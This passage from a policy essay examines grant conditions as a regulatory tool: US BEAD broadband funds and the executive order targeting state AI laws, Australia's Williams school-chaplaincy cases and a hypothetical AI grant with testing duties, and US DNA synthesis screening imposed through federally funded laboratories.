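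By the time the bill reached the Senate floor, it offered $500 million in new BEAD funds for AI infrastructure. A state that took a share would have had to pause most of its AI laws. Maria Cantwell, a Democrat from Washington, argued that the wording also put a state's share of the original $42.45 billion at risk, which Cruz denied. The disagreement mattered for leverage because the new money, divided evenly, came to only $10 million a state, which a large state could easily have turned down.

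Many Republicans disliked the provision too. Seventeen Republican governors wrote to congressional leaders against it, and Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee worried about its effect on her state's law protecting musicians from AI imitations of their voices. Blackburn negotiated a five-year version with exceptions, then abandoned it. On 1 July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 for her amendment to remove the provision, with only Thom Tillis of North Carolina voting against the amendment.

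Opposition was weaker than the margin suggests, because Cruz voted for removal once he knew he would lose. Even so, Congress had considered and rejected tying broadband money to state AI laws. Republican leaders looked at adding a ban to the annual defence bill later that year, but left it out.

### The executive order of December 2025

Trump returned to the idea on 11 December 2025 with Executive Order 14365, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2025). An executive order instructs federal agencies and cannot repeal a state law. This one gave the Commerce Department 90 days to publish a review identifying "onerous" state AI laws. At a minimum, the review had to include laws that require models "to alter their truthful outputs" and laws that might force developers or deployers to disclose or report information in ways that violate the Constitution.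 Commerce could therefore list an incident reporting law if it thought the reports amounted to unlawfully compelled speech.

The first funding provision required NTIA to issue a BEAD notice making states with listed laws "ineligible for non-deployment funds, to the maximum extent allowed by Federal law". It did not affect construction money. NTIA had originally allocated California about $1.86 billion, and the state's construction grant came to $1.42 billion, so the provision put at most about $440 million at risk.

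A rural state with no ambitious AI law could have more to lose per resident than California. In October 2025 Nebraska budgeted only $58.7 million of its $405.3 million for contracts and subgrants, according to figures attached to NTIA's (2025) grant terms. It listed another $319.2 million as "other direct costs", probably mostly money it did not need for construction. That is about $160 per resident, compared with about $11 for California's $440 million. The leftover broadband money was therefore a poor tool for changing California's behaviour, if that was NTIA's purpose.

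The second provision was potentially much larger. Trump told every agency to review its discretionary grants, meaning those where officials choose the recipients, and determine whether they could require a state to have no conflicting AI law. A state that already had one could qualify by signing a binding agreement "not to enforce any such laws during the performance period". The law would remain in place, but developers could ignore it until the grant ended. Medicaid and other programmes that pay states by formula were not covered.

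The order also called for a proposal to Congress for a national framework that would spare state laws on child safety and on a state government's own purchase and use of AI. A rule that state hospitals must test their software would fit the exception for government use. But these exceptions applied only to the proposal, and the funding provisions had none. ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026) reported that the White House did say it would not target laws that prevent fraud or protect consumers and children.

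### The missed deadlines

The Justice Department acted first. In a memo of 9 January 2026, it set up a task force to challenge state AI laws. The Commerce review and the BEAD notice were due on 11 March. According to Axios' *Trump's missed AI deadlines* (2026), Commerce had neither completed nor announced the review by 24 April.

On 30 June Arielle Roth, the head of NTIA, told a House subcommittee that there was a "symbiotic relationship" between broadband and AI, but that NTIA had made "no final decision" on the notice and had not finished its review. Roll Call's *Billions in rural broadband funds still on hold* (2026) also reported that she promised to issue guidance on the leftover money "this summer".

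On 3 September, NTIA invited states to apply for only some of the $21 billion, to connect homes and businesses that earlier rounds had missed, and said it would deal with other uses later. The next day it said more guidance was not coming right away (Neenan, 2026, *More Non-Deployment Guidance Not Coming Soon, NTIA Says*). At the end of the month, six senators from both parties wrote to the Commerce Department asking for the guidance, which Keith (2026) described as "long-delayed" in *Senators Press NTIA on BEAD Non-Deployment Funds*.

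As of early December 2026, NTIA is not known to have issued the AI notice or refused a state money under it. An Associated Press report carried by ABC News in June found no sign that the White House had acted on its threats to sue states over AI laws or withhold funds. It is unclear how much of the delay is related to AI. Roth told the subcommittee that NTIA was proceeding cautiously so that the money would produce measurable results and not duplicate other spending, concerns the agency would have faced even without Trump's order.

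Even a published list would have little immediate legal effect. The law firm Baker Botts noted in *March 2026 Federal Deadlines That Will Reshape the AI Regulatory Landscape* that state laws remain enforceable until a court blocks them, which could take months or years.

### California takes the money and disputes the terms

California's recent dispute with NTIA over broadband terms gives some idea of what a state might do if the AI notice ever appears. NTIA added the terms, which do not concern AI, to the BEAD agreement as Term 50 in November 2025, a few weeks before Trump's order.

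Under Term 50, a state promises not to enforce laws that regulate the price or terms of internet service, or net neutrality rules, which stop providers from blocking or slowing particular websites or charging for faster delivery. The promise covers any company that receives BEAD money, along with its affiliates, everywhere the company operates in the state, including areas without BEAD funding. NTIA argued that applying such laws in those areas could still raise a provider's costs and put its BEAD projects at risk.

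The promise lasts as long as the federal interest in a BEAD network, which continues for ten years after the year in which the project closes. If a project closed in 2030, the network's owner would be protected until the end of 2040. Dayen (2026), in *Trump Administration Could Nullify California Internet Protections*, calculated that California would give up enforcement for 14 years and noted that the promise also covered future laws.

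On 31 August 2026 the administration formally offered California $1.42 billion to connect 270,000 homes and businesses, about $5,300 each. Most of the money would go to large companies, including Comcast, AT&T and Amazon. The state had until 1 November to accept. *Throw it Back?* (Hearn, 2026) reported that Barbara van Schewick, a Stanford law professor, urged Governor Gavin Newsom to refuse. Public Knowledge, a group that campaigns for an open internet, estimated that the terms could cost Californians up to $16 billion through 2040.

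Johnson (2026) reported on 3 November in *California accepts big broadband money from Trump* that California, under Governor Gavin Newsom, was the last state to accept BEAD broadband funding and would stand by its net neutrality laws. The state also wanted to keep its "carrier of last resort" rules, which require a phone company to serve anyone in its area who asks, according to Neenan (2026) in *California Accepts BEAD Funding, But Disputes Trump White House Conditions*. Its utilities commission sent the Commerce Department a letter arguing that the funding terms were vague and did not override state law. Two days later, Neenan (2026) reported in *NTIA Not Swayed by California Public Utility Letter on BEAD Conditions* that the administration was giving the letter little weight.

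Accepting the grant makes more sense if California doubts that the terms will hold. If Public Knowledge is right and the terms are fully enforceable, the state gives up $16 billion to get $1.42 billion. But if the chance of enforcement is below about 9%, the expected cost is less than the grant. This comparison is crude because the $16 billion is the upper end of an estimate by a group that opposed the terms, and because consumers would bear the cost while the state government gets the credit for new connections. Better internet may also be worth more to those 270,000 homes and businesses than the amount of the grant. Still, the comparison suggests why a government might sign terms that its own lawyers plan to contest.

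California may find the terms harder to escape than its letter implies. The federal government can end a grant that no longer serves "the program goals or agency priorities", a remedy Ottawa has been reluctant to use in health care. Term 50 provides another means of enforcement, because each state must copy the promise word for word into its contracts with internet providers. If California then tried to enforce its net neutrality law against AT&T, the company could rely on its contract in court, even if the federal government took no action.

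NTIA's leaflet for providers, *BEAD Subgrantees* (2026), describes the promise as "an enforceable contractual right". It advises providers not to sign any contract that omits or changes the promise, and to report the state to a federal official. So the letter may matter less than the contracts. California risks the whole grant if it leaves the promise out of them, but including it gives providers a defence against the state's own laws.

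New York has a similar problem with a law that caps broadband prices for low-income households. Before it had signed any contracts with providers, the state's broadband office said that they "must follow all applicable laws", including the price cap, according to Broadband Breakfast's *NTIA to BEAD Winners*. No court is known to have decided whether either state can enforce its laws against companies that hold such contracts.

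Protecting AI developers this way would be harder because the companies that sign BEAD contracts are internet providers. Amazon is one of them and also develops AI, so an AI clause modelled on Term 50 could protect it from California's AI law. OpenAI and Anthropic would have no BEAD contract to rely on. To protect them, the federal government would have to withhold money itself or write a promise that companies outside the programme could enforce.

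### The legal limits

The US Constitution gives Congress the power to tax and spend for the "general welfare", and the Supreme Court has long held that Congress can use this power to pursue aims that it could not legislate directly. Unlike the Canadian courts, the Court has also set fairly specific limits on grant conditions.

*Pennhurst State School and Hospital v. Halderman* (1981) began as a lawsuit over dangerous conditions at a Pennsylvania institution for people with intellectual disabilities. The state received federal money under a 1975 act that declared a right to treatment in the setting that least restricted a person's liberty, and the residents argued that Pennsylvania therefore had to provide it. The Court disagreed, because Congress had not clearly made that right a condition of the money. Justice William Rehnquist compared federal grants to contracts, which a state can accept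 only if it knows the terms. He also doubted that Congress meant to impose such an expensive duty in return for the $1.6 million Pennsylvania received in 1976.

The AI provision looks weak on this point because the 2021 law does not make broadband money depend on a state's AI policy, and Trump's order does not define "onerous". A published list would show states which existing laws were a problem, but legislators drafting a new bill would still have to guess. *Pennhurst* also warned against surprising states with new terms after they have accepted a grant, and by December 2025 states had spent more than two years planning around their BEAD allocations. NTIA could reply that no state has yet received the leftover money, which is a reasonable answer to the complaint about surprise but does not make the 2021 law clearer.

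California's complaint that Term 50 is vague seems to rest on the same principle. The complaint is unconvincing for net neutrality, which the term defines in some detail. The ban on any law that "directly or indirectly regulates in any way" the rates or terms of service is much less clear. It could cover anything from a price cap to a deadline for repairs.

**Relatedness.** In 1984 Congress told states to set a minimum drinking age of 21 or lose 5% of certain highway grants. South Dakota, which let 19-year-olds buy weak beer, sued. In *South Dakota v. Dole* (1987) the Supreme Court upheld the condition 7–2. It accepted that the condition related to safe interstate travel, one of the main purposes of highway money, because teenagers were driving to neighbouring states to drink. Justice Sandra Day O'Connor dissented because the rule stopped teenagers from drinking even when they were not about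 to drive.

Trump's order seems written with this objection in mind, since NTIA's notice would have to explain how a "fragmented" set of state AI laws threatens BEAD networks and the growth of AI applications that depend on them. There is some connection, because AI services need fast networks and providers can use AI to run them. But a law that makes OpenAI publish a safety plan has very little to do with whether a farm in Nebraska gets broadband. The connection is even weaker for money that a state would spend on laptops or digital training. Term 50 is easier to defend on this point because price rules directly affect what a provider can earn from a new network. But the Supreme Court has never struck down a grant condition for being unrelated, so a state could not count on winning with this argument alone.

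**Coercion.** The Affordable Care Act of 2010 required states to extend Medicaid, the health insurance programme for people with low incomes, to most poor adults. A state that refused could lose its existing Medicaid money as well as the new funds. In *NFIB v. Sebelius* (2012), seven of the nine justices found the threat to existing money unconstitutional. Chief Justice John Roberts called it "a gun to the head", because the threatened loss exceeded 10% of an average state's budget. South Dakota had risked less than half of 1% of its budget in *Dole*. After the ruling, the federal government could withhold only the new Medicaid money from a state that declined to expand the programme.

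California's $440 million is about 0.14% of the roughly $321 billion budget it adopted for 2025–26, and it would lose the money only once. A court would almost certainly not call that coercion. The same arithmetic makes the threat less effective, because a state can afford to call the bluff. The provision on discretionary grants might be different if many agencies used it against one state at once, but the order asked them only to study the possibility. (This is the American test that Bouthillier suggested Canadian judges could borrow.)

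The AI provision's greatest weakness is probably that it comes from a president rather than Congress. *Pennhurst*, *Dole* and *NFIB* all involved conditions in acts of Congress. Doris Matsui, a California Democrat, told Roth at the June hearing that Congress "did not condition broadband funding on whether a state regulates AI". Mike Masnick made the argument more broadly in Techdirt's *Trump Pretends To Block State AI Laws; Media Pretends That’s Legal* (2025), noting that Trump's own order calls for Congress to act.

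A close precedent comes from Trump's first term. In 2017 he ordered agencies to withhold grants from "sanctuary" cities and counties, those that limited their help with immigration enforcement. San Francisco and Santa Clara County sued, and in 2018 the federal appeals court for the western states ruled for them. Congress had not authorised the condition, and had repeatedly considered and rejected similar legislation. The government argued that the order applied only as far as the law allowed, but the court held that this did not make it lawful, because its plain purpose was to withhold the money. Trump's AI order contains a similar qualification, and the Senate had voted 99 to 1 against a similar proposal five months before the order.

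NTIA's strongest argument is that Congress gave it broad authority over BEAD. For Term 50, it cited its power to issue guidance so that projects proceed in a "timely and effective manner". Some judges have been receptive to this kind of argument. In 2020 the federal appeals court for New York upheld immigration conditions that the Justice Department had placed on police grants, finding support for them in the grant statute. But those conditions tied law enforcement grants to law enforcement cooperation. A court would have to read the BEAD statute much more generously to find that a power to keep broadband projects on schedule and effective also lets NTIA penalise a state for its AI laws.

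Congress could remove this last problem by writing the condition into law. The administration has asked Congress to override state AI laws directly, but both parties sharply criticized a draft House bill in June 2026. Meanwhile, a state may struggle to get a court to rule on the BEAD provision until NTIA refuses that state money.

The same limits would apply to a condition that promoted AI safety. Suppose Congress offered states $500 million for hospital software and required hospitals to report serious AI failures within 72 hours. That requirement would be clear and related to the software being funded, and a state could refuse it without losing Medicaid. A president who added the same requirement to BEAD by executive order would face most of the objections that Trump faces now.

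### Whether the threat deterred state laws

California, New York and Illinois have gone furthest in regulating "frontier" developers, which train the most capable AI models. All three require large developers to plan against catastrophes such as a biological attack or a large-scale hack. The details below come from The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) and, for the Illinois audits, from the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

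| Law | Signed | In force from | Main duties for large developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | September 2025 | January 2026 | Publish a safety framework, report serious incidents within 15 days and protect whistleblowers |
| New York, RAISE Act | December 2025 | January 2027 | Publish a safety framework and report serious incidents within 72 hours |
| Illinois, SB 315 | July 2026 | January 2027 | Follow a published safety framework, with independent audits every year from 2028 |

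California passed its law before Trump's order, so it offers little evidence of whether the order deters states from regulating AI, except that California has kept the law since. New York is a better test because Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act just over a week after the order, though only after legislators had agreed to weaken it. The version they had passed in June 2025 allowed fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and banned the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The final version caps the first fine at $1 million and drops the ban. Industry had lobbied hard for changes, and Hochul wanted the law to resemble California's. The federal threat may have strengthened their case, but it was probably not the main reason for the changes.

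The clearest sign that the order failed to deter state AI laws is that Illinois legislators passed a stricter bill several months later, with nearly unanimous support from both parties. The sponsor, state senator Mary Edly-Allen, dismissed Trump's threat, telling the Associated Press that Illinois was "pretty independent". Illinois had reason to be careful, because it and California were the last two states waiting for NTIA to approve their construction plans. At the June hearing, Nanette Barragán, a California Democrat, asked Roth whether anyone had told her to slow California's application, and Roth said no. No public evidence connects either delay to AI laws.

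The number of bills also gives little sign that the threat to broadband grants deterred states. *Trump Bid to Block State AI Rules Hits Deadline* (Seddiq, 2026) reported that dozens of states were moving ahead with AI measures when the March deadline arrived. By June, legislators had introduced more AI bills than in 2025, Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum told the Associated Press, and Republicans had written some of them. The threat may still have deterred some bills, since AI was becoming a bigger public issue and legislators might otherwise have introduced even more.

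The bills had also become narrower, as legislators moved from holding developers broadly responsible for bias or harm to regulating specific subjects such as chatbots that talk to children. Most of the pressure to narrow them began before Trump's order. Newsom vetoed a more demanding AI safety bill in 2024, and in August 2025 Colorado postponed its law on algorithmic discrimination, the only state law that the order singled out.

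The best evidence for deterrence comes from Republican states. In Utah, a bill by Republican state representative Doug Fiefia would have required AI companies to publish safety and child protection plans, but it failed in the 2026 session. Bloomberg Government's *AI Bills Stall in GOP States Despite Lingering Safety Concerns* quoted a former Democratic congressman named Carson, who wondered whether the people at legislative "choke points" would "get intimidated". Fiefia said he was not discouraged and expected the debate to return the next year, perhaps with a stronger bill. The bill may have failed for unrelated reasons, or because Republican leaders in Utah worried more about opposing a president from their own party than about losing broadband money. In the second case, Trump might have had the same effect without threatening any grants.

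The BEAD provision was a weak threat because states could doubt that they would lose the money. If California's legislators saw a 10% chance of losing the full $440 million, the expected penalty was $44 million, and each missed deadline gave them reason to lower that estimate. States also gained nothing by cooperating, since a state with no AI laws was still waiting for the same guidance as California at the end of September 2026.

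## Australia's school chaplains: when the money goes to a private body

Broadband and child care money both go first to a state or province, which then passes federal terms on to private companies. A national government could instead pay the companies directly. The High Court of Australia, the country's final court, accepts almost any condition on a federal grant to a state, but in 2012 and again in 2014 it ruled that the federal government could not pay a Christian organisation to put a chaplain in a state school.

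### Section 96 and the uniform tax cases

Section 51 of Australia's constitution lists most of the subjects on which the federal Parliament can legislate, and schooling is not one of them. Parliament can still influence schooling through section 96, which lets it give money to any state "on such terms and conditions as the Parliament thinks fit" (*Commonwealth of Australia Constitution Act*, AustLII).

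The framers may have intended only modest grants, such as temporary help for poorer states. But in 1926 the High Court upheld federal grants for road building, which was outside federal power, even though the terms gave federal authorities close control over the work. In 1939 it upheld a grant that states had to pass straight to wheat growers, which meant a state's role could be little more than passing on federal money.

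The hardest test came during the Second World War, when the federal government wanted to be the only government taxing incomes. Parliament raised federal rates, to 90% on the highest earnings, and offered a yearly payment to each state that imposed no income tax. South Australia's payment was £2.36 million, about 53% of all the tax the state had collected in 1940–41. Its residents could hardly have paid a state income tax on top of the new federal one.

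Four states sued, arguing that the offer was coercive because they could not afford to refuse it. In *South Australia v. The Commonwealth* (1942), the High Court of Australia upheld the grants by four votes to one. "Temptation is not compulsion," wrote Chief Justice John Latham, adding that a man who hits someone for £1,000 cannot plead that he had no choice. An American court applying *NFIB v. Sebelius* today might well disagree, because South Australia stood to lose so much of its revenue.

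Victoria and New South Wales challenged the grants again in the 1950s. In *The State of Victoria v. The Commonwealth* (1957), all seven judges of the High Court of Australia upheld them. Chief Justice Owen Dixon suggested that he might have read section 96 more narrowly if earlier cases had not settled the matter. But four of the seven struck down a separate rule that made it an offence to pay state income tax before federal income tax. States could refuse the grants, at least in law, but taxpayers had to obey this rule, so it needed support from one of Parliament's lawmaking powers. The majority held that the power over taxation did not extend that far.

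On this reading, Parliament could almost certainly offer Queensland money on condition that its hospitals test their AI systems, or even that Queensland pass an incident reporting law.

### The chaplain at Darling Heights

Prime Minister John Howard announced the National School Chaplaincy Program in October 2006, with A$90 million over three years, soon raised to A$165 million. No act of Parliament set up the programme. Officials wrote guidelines, Parliament approved the money in its annual budget acts, and the government signed contracts with the organisations that supplied the chaplains.

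One of these was Scripture Union Queensland, a company whose stated purposes include making "God's Good News known to children". In November 2007 it agreed to provide a chaplain at Darling Heights State School. The chaplain could comfort grieving students and give religious advice to anyone who asked, but could not try to convert them. By October 2010 the federal government had paid Scripture Union A$93,063 for this in four instalments. Ronald Williams, who had four children at the school, sued that December.

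In *Williams v Commonwealth of Australia* (2012), the High Court of Australia held by six to one that the contract and the payments were beyond the federal government's powers. The court rejected Williams's argument about religion because the constitution's ban on religious tests applies to federal offices, and the chaplain did not hold one.

A budget act lets money leave the treasury, but the Court had held in 2009 that it does not by itself authorise the government to spend that money on a particular purpose. The authority therefore had to come from another act or from the executive's own powers. No other act covered the chaplain, and the executive's powers did not extend to this contract. Those powers allow ministers to run their departments, carry out acts of Parliament and take some action as a national government, such as responding to an economic crisis.

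Both sides at first assumed that ministers could spend on any subject on which Parliament could legislate. Chief Justice Robert French rejected that assumption, relying partly on the federal character of the constitution. He quoted Alfred Deakin, the first federal attorney-general, who had observed that wherever federal executive power extends, state power generally shrinks. Queensland seems to have lost little power here, since Scripture Union still had to follow the state's rules for school chaplains. But the contract did not need Queensland's acceptance, as a section 96 grant would have.

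### Parliament's repair, and why it failed

The ruling threatened many spending schemes as well as chaplaincy. Parliament legislated within days to protect over 400 schemes, according to the Australian Constitution Centre's *High Court Case Study the Williams Case* (2023). A new section 32B in the federal finance law let the government make payments and sign contracts that were otherwise beyond its power, as long as regulations listed the programme. The entry for chaplaincy described its aim as helping school communities support their students' wellbeing.

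Williams sued again. The government now had the statute it had lacked in 2012, so the main question was whether Parliament had the power to pass it. In *Williams v Commonwealth of Australia* (2014), usually called *Williams (No 2)*, the High Court of Australia read section 32B as covering only programmes that fall within a federal lawmaking power. The defendants argued that two such powers supported the chaplaincy programme.

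The first was Parliament's power over "benefits to students". The judges took this to mean material aid that meets a need people have because they are students, and that usually spares them a cost. They contrasted the chaplain with an earlier scheme that paid nursing homes a daily sum for each eligible patient. Those payments were benefits because each was for an identified person. Any student at Darling Heights could talk to the chaplain, but no payment was tied to a particular student. (Justice Susan Crennan agreed with the result but had reservations about this part of the reasoning, according to the University of Notre Dame Australia's *On the Case*.)

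Scripture Union also relied on the corporations power, which covers foreign corporations and Australian trading or financial ones. The Court was willing to assume that Scripture Union was a trading corporation, but said this would make no difference, because a law that lets the government sign a contract with a corporation does not regulate anything the corporation does. The judges contrasted this with the law in the *Work Choices* case of 2006, which set rules for how corporations treated their employees.

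The government also argued that it could spend on anything reasonably seen as being of national benefit. The judges found it hard to think of a programme that Parliament would not see that way, so the limit would have excluded almost nothing. The states had been consulted and had supported the chaplains, but their agreement could not give the federal government a power it lacked, and the government had not used section 96.

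All six states intervened in the second case to support Williams's argument that the payments were invalid. They presumably objected more to the federal government being able to bypass them than to the chaplains.

The Court left section 32B in force for other programmes. The section is part of what is now called the *Financial Framework (Supplementary Powers) Act 1997*, which had new regulations as recently as August 2026. Each programme on the list still needs its own connection to a federal power, and many have never been challenged.

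### How the programme survived

The federal government kept the chaplains by paying the states and territories to run the programme. Scott Ryan, the parliamentary secretary in charge, invited them to take it on and described the main change as "an administrative one" in *National School Chaplaincy Programme go ahead* (2014).

The Australian Government's *Project Agreement for the National School Chaplaincy Programme*, which ran from October 2014, provided up to A$20,000 a year per school, or A$24,000 in remote areas. Taking part was voluntary, and chaplains could come from any faith but could not seek converts. The agreement was worth up to A$242.35 million, including about A$7 million for the states' administrative costs.

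The federal government's position changed more, as it no longer had a contract with the organisation that employed the chaplain. The new agreement stated that the parties did not intend any of it to be legally enforceable, and a state could leave at any time by giving written notice. Panels in each state, with members from government, Catholic and independent schools, chose which schools got the money. The main federal safeguard was that each year's payment depended on a report from the state.

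That arrangement has still come with detailed terms. The Australian Government's *National Student Wellbeing Program* (2023), the current version of the chaplaincy program, offers A$307.18 million for the 2023 to 2027 school years and allows secular wellbeing officers as well as chaplains. Each chaplain or officer must take a course on cyberbullying from the federal online safety regulator within three months of starting. States must publish a list of participating schools and keep a register of complaints.

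The federal government can also recover unspent money by deducting it from later funding. The Australian Department of Education's *Checklist of Annual Reporting NSWP* shows that the Australian Capital Territory expected a deduction of A$403,536 from its 2024 funding, about 41% of its usual annual allocation.

### A grant to an AI company with a testing condition

Suppose, with invented figures, that the Australian government offers a Melbourne company A$20 million to develop an AI assistant. In return, the company must let an outside evaluator test the model before release and must report serious failures within 72 hours. Such a grant is realistic because the May 2026 federal budget included up to A$70 million for "AI Accelerator" grants, according to MLex's *Australia proposes A$70m 'AI Accelerator' grants in federal budget* (2026).

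After *Williams*, a line in the budget would probably not be enough to authorise the spending, but the government can use other statutes. The Australian Government's *Explanatory Statement, Industry Research and Development (AI Adopt Program) Instrument 2024* (2024) describes one that lets a minister set up industry and research programmes through an instrument that Parliament can veto. Ed Husic, then industry minister, used that statute in May 2024 to set up the AI Adopt programme. The Australian Government's *Industry Research and Development (AI Adopt Program) Instrument 2024* (2024) has a clause specifying the legislative power behind the spending, the issue on which the chaplaincy funding failed.

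The corporations power is the obvious basis for funding the Melbourne company, but *Williams (No 2)* limits how Parliament can use it. A law that merely authorised the A$20 million would fail for the same reason Scripture Union's argument did. Parliament would have to regulate the company's conduct, for example by requiring every trading or foreign corporation that releases such a model to have it tested first. Such a law would probably be valid under *Work Choices*. Parliament could then offer money towards the cost of testing, and the payment would much more plausibly be part of a law about corporations. The funding condition would then hardly matter, though, because the duty to test would also bind companies that refused the grant.

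Other powers might support the payment without a general duty to test. Parliament can legislate on postal, telephone and "other like services", which may well include an online AI assistant. Its power over overseas and interstate trade could cover a product sold across state borders, and its defence power could cover tests for military or cyber risks. The High Court has not applied any of these powers to an AI grant.

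| Route | What would have to support it | Who would owe the duty to test |
|---|---|---|
| Grant to Victoria, which pays the company | Section 96 | Victoria, which would have to pass the duty on |
| Contract with the company, backed only by the budget | The executive's own powers, probably not enough | The company, if the contract is valid |
| Contract under a general spending statute | A matching federal power, such as communications | The company |
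| Law requiring corporations to test, with money to help | Probably the corporations power | Every corporation covered, with or without a grant |

So the obstacle is probably smaller for AI companies than it was for chaplains. A chaplain talking to children in one Queensland school has little connection to any of the listed federal powers, while an AI developer is usually a trading corporation that sells to customers in every state over a communications network.

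But a grant for an AI tutor in Queensland's state schools would look much more like the Darling Heights contract. The government might do better to buy a licence for each eligible student who would otherwise have to buy one, as it paid nursing homes for each patient. A university laboratory or a charity that tests models could also be harder to fund this way, because it may not be a trading corporation.

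If a court found the contract invalid, the government would presumably also lose the company's promises to test and report. Williams sued three years after Scripture Union signed its contract, and an AI company could release several models in that time.

Paying through Victoria would be legally safer, and the wheat case suggests that the federal government could require the state to pass the money on. But the federal government would then depend on Victoria to enforce the testing terms against a company that the state might want to keep in Melbourne.

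### Why Canada may not follow

No Canadian court has imposed the Australian limit on payments to private bodies, and Ottawa already funds AI companies directly. A lawyer for Quebec could still cite *Williams* to argue that such payments let a federal government bypass the provinces.

Canadian judges would not have to accept that argument. Australia's High Court could cite section 96 as the proper route for funding something outside federal power, but Canada's constitution has no equivalent, and the 1991 ruling on the Canada Assistance Plan weighs against the argument.

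If Canadian courts adopted the Australian approach, Canada's federal government would find it harder than Australia's to defend a grant to an AI company, because Canada's Parliament has no general power to regulate corporations. The government would have to justify the grant under the same uncertain powers it would need for an AI statute.

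## DNA synthesis screening: reaching private suppliers through publicly funded customers

Scripture Union received the federal money whose terms it had promised to follow, but companies that make DNA to order are not funded by the US government. It has tried to change their safety practices by telling the laboratories it funds which suppliers they may use. If the method works, a government could use it to influence an AI developer's safety practices through the publicly funded hospitals that buy its software.

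A researcher who needs a piece of DNA can send the sequence to a supplier and receive the molecule by mail. Some laboratories also own "benchtop" machines that make DNA on site. Scientists use synthetic DNA to develop vaccines, tests and medicines, but someone could also use it to make a dangerous virus. Many suppliers therefore screen their orders and customers, checking whether a sequence is linked to a dangerous pathogen or toxin and whether the buyer has a legitimate reason to want it. If either check raises a concern, they ask questions and may refuse the order or report it.

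Screening costs money and brings in no revenue, so a supplier that skips it can charge less. In December 2006, a US advisory board recommended tying federal research funding to the use of suppliers that screened, according to *The evolution of the United States nucleic acid screening policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026). The government instead issued guidance in 2010 that was voluntary even for laboratories with federal grants. In 2015, the J. Craig Venter Institute, a genomics research centre, found that most suppliers followed the guidance anyway. But it noted that federal grantees and contractors made up "a very large percentage" of US customers, so a purchasing rule would give companies a strong incentive to comply.

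California tried something similar in 2022 with a law on synthetic gene purchases by its public universities. The federal rule came from President Joe Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI, partly because officials worried that AI could help people design biological weapons.

### The 2024 framework, step by step

The White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) published the rule on 29 April 2024 as the Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening. ("Nucleic acid" covers both DNA and RNA.) It was meant to work like this:

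1. A research agency, such as the National Science Foundation, adds a term to its life science grants. Laboratories that take the money must buy synthetic DNA and benchtop machines only from suppliers that follow the framework.
2. A supplier publishes an attestation, a statement that it screens orders and customers, reports suspicious orders and keeps records.
3. Before ordering, the laboratory looks for the attestation on the supplier's website or asks for a copy.
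4. A supplier without one loses the order. It can start screening, or give up its federally funded customers.

Only the laboratory has an agreement with the government. A supplier that ignores the framework breaks no grant term and owes no penalty, so its reason to comply is commercial.

Suppose, with invented figures, that a supplier makes $5 million a year in profit before screening costs, and that screening every order would cost $600,000 a year. If half the profit comes from federally funded laboratories, refusing to screen puts $2.5 million at risk, so the supplier will screen. The break-even share is 12% ($600,000 divided by $5 million). A supplier that sells almost entirely to private companies would fall below that share.

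A supplier above that share would probably save little money by screening only the orders from funded laboratories. It would have to sort its customers by funding source, and it would already have the software and staff for screening. A condition on public money could therefore also protect against misuse by private buyers.

Some suppliers noticed the rule. Molecular Assemblies opens its *Attestation to White House Nucleic Acid Screening Framework* by acknowledging that recipients of federal research funding must buy from suppliers that comply. Bio-Synthesis' *Does Biosynthesis adhere to the guidelines* includes a sample statement recognising that funded customers would rely on that statement before buying.

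These statements show that the demand for attestations reached both companies, but not that either changed how it screened. Large suppliers had been screening for years, and five formed the International Gene Synthesis Consortium in 2009 to agree on a common procedure. *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Mehta and Hopkins, 2026) reports that by 2024 major suppliers commonly screened orders, while smaller ones did so inconsistently. Any change in practice would therefore have come mostly from smaller companies, and nobody seems to have measured it.

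### The 2025 order and the missed deadlines

The framework had little time to work. OSTP's announcement, *Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* (2024), said agencies would impose the purchasing rule within 180 days, or by late October 2024. But the rule was due to start on 26 April 2025, according to *Customers* (2025), a guide for laboratories from the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security. By then President Trump had rescinded Biden's AI order, which left the framework's standing in doubt.

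On 5 May 2025, nine days after the start date, Trump signed an order, *Improving the Safety and Security of Biological Research* (White House, 2025), that gave OSTP 90 days to revise or replace the framework. Trump wanted stronger enforcement of screening, but the order left laboratories with a rule that the government had promised to change. It is unclear whether any agency ever enforced the 2024 version.

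| Deadline | What was due | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Late October 2024 | Agencies impose the purchasing rule | The start date became 26 April 2025 |
| 3 August 2025 | OSTP revises or replaces the framework | The White House published a replacement on 5 November 2026, 15 months late |
| 1 November 2025 | The administration proposes legislation for research without federal funding | It is unclear whether the administration met this deadline |
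| 13 October 2026 | The 2024 framework's stricter second stage begins | The framework was still awaiting replacement |
| October 2027 | The new policy takes full effect | Not yet due |

The delay did harm because a supplier deciding whether to pay for screening needs to know that its customers will still have to ask for it next year. One president created the condition by executive order, and the next reopened it within days of it taking effect. The new policy also rests on executive authority, so a later administration can rewrite it.

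### The November 2026 policy

The replacement addresses the weakest part of the 2024 framework, which let suppliers vouch for themselves. A university purchasing officer could read a supplier's attestation but could not tell whether the screening worked. Under the new policy, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) will set standards and test the screening tools, and the health department will keep a public list of approved suppliers, according to CITI Program's *National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*. Laboratories will then only have to check whether a supplier is on the list.

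*New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* (2026), from the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a non-profit security organisation, describes the policy's other terms. Approved suppliers must verify their customers, report flagged orders and keep records for at least eight years. NIST will also run surprise "red-team" exercises to test whether suppliers and screening tools catch what they should. New benchtop machines may run only jobs that a verified screening tool has authorised, apart from limited offline use.

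Laboratories face much heavier penalties than before. A violation can end funding immediately and block new funding for up to five years, and the government can count one researcher's violation against the whole institution. The policy also ties compliance to the False Claims Act, a law against defrauding the government. Under the Act, the government can recover three times its losses, and insiders can sue on its behalf for a share of the money, so a laboratory technician who knows about a forbidden purchase has a reason to report it.

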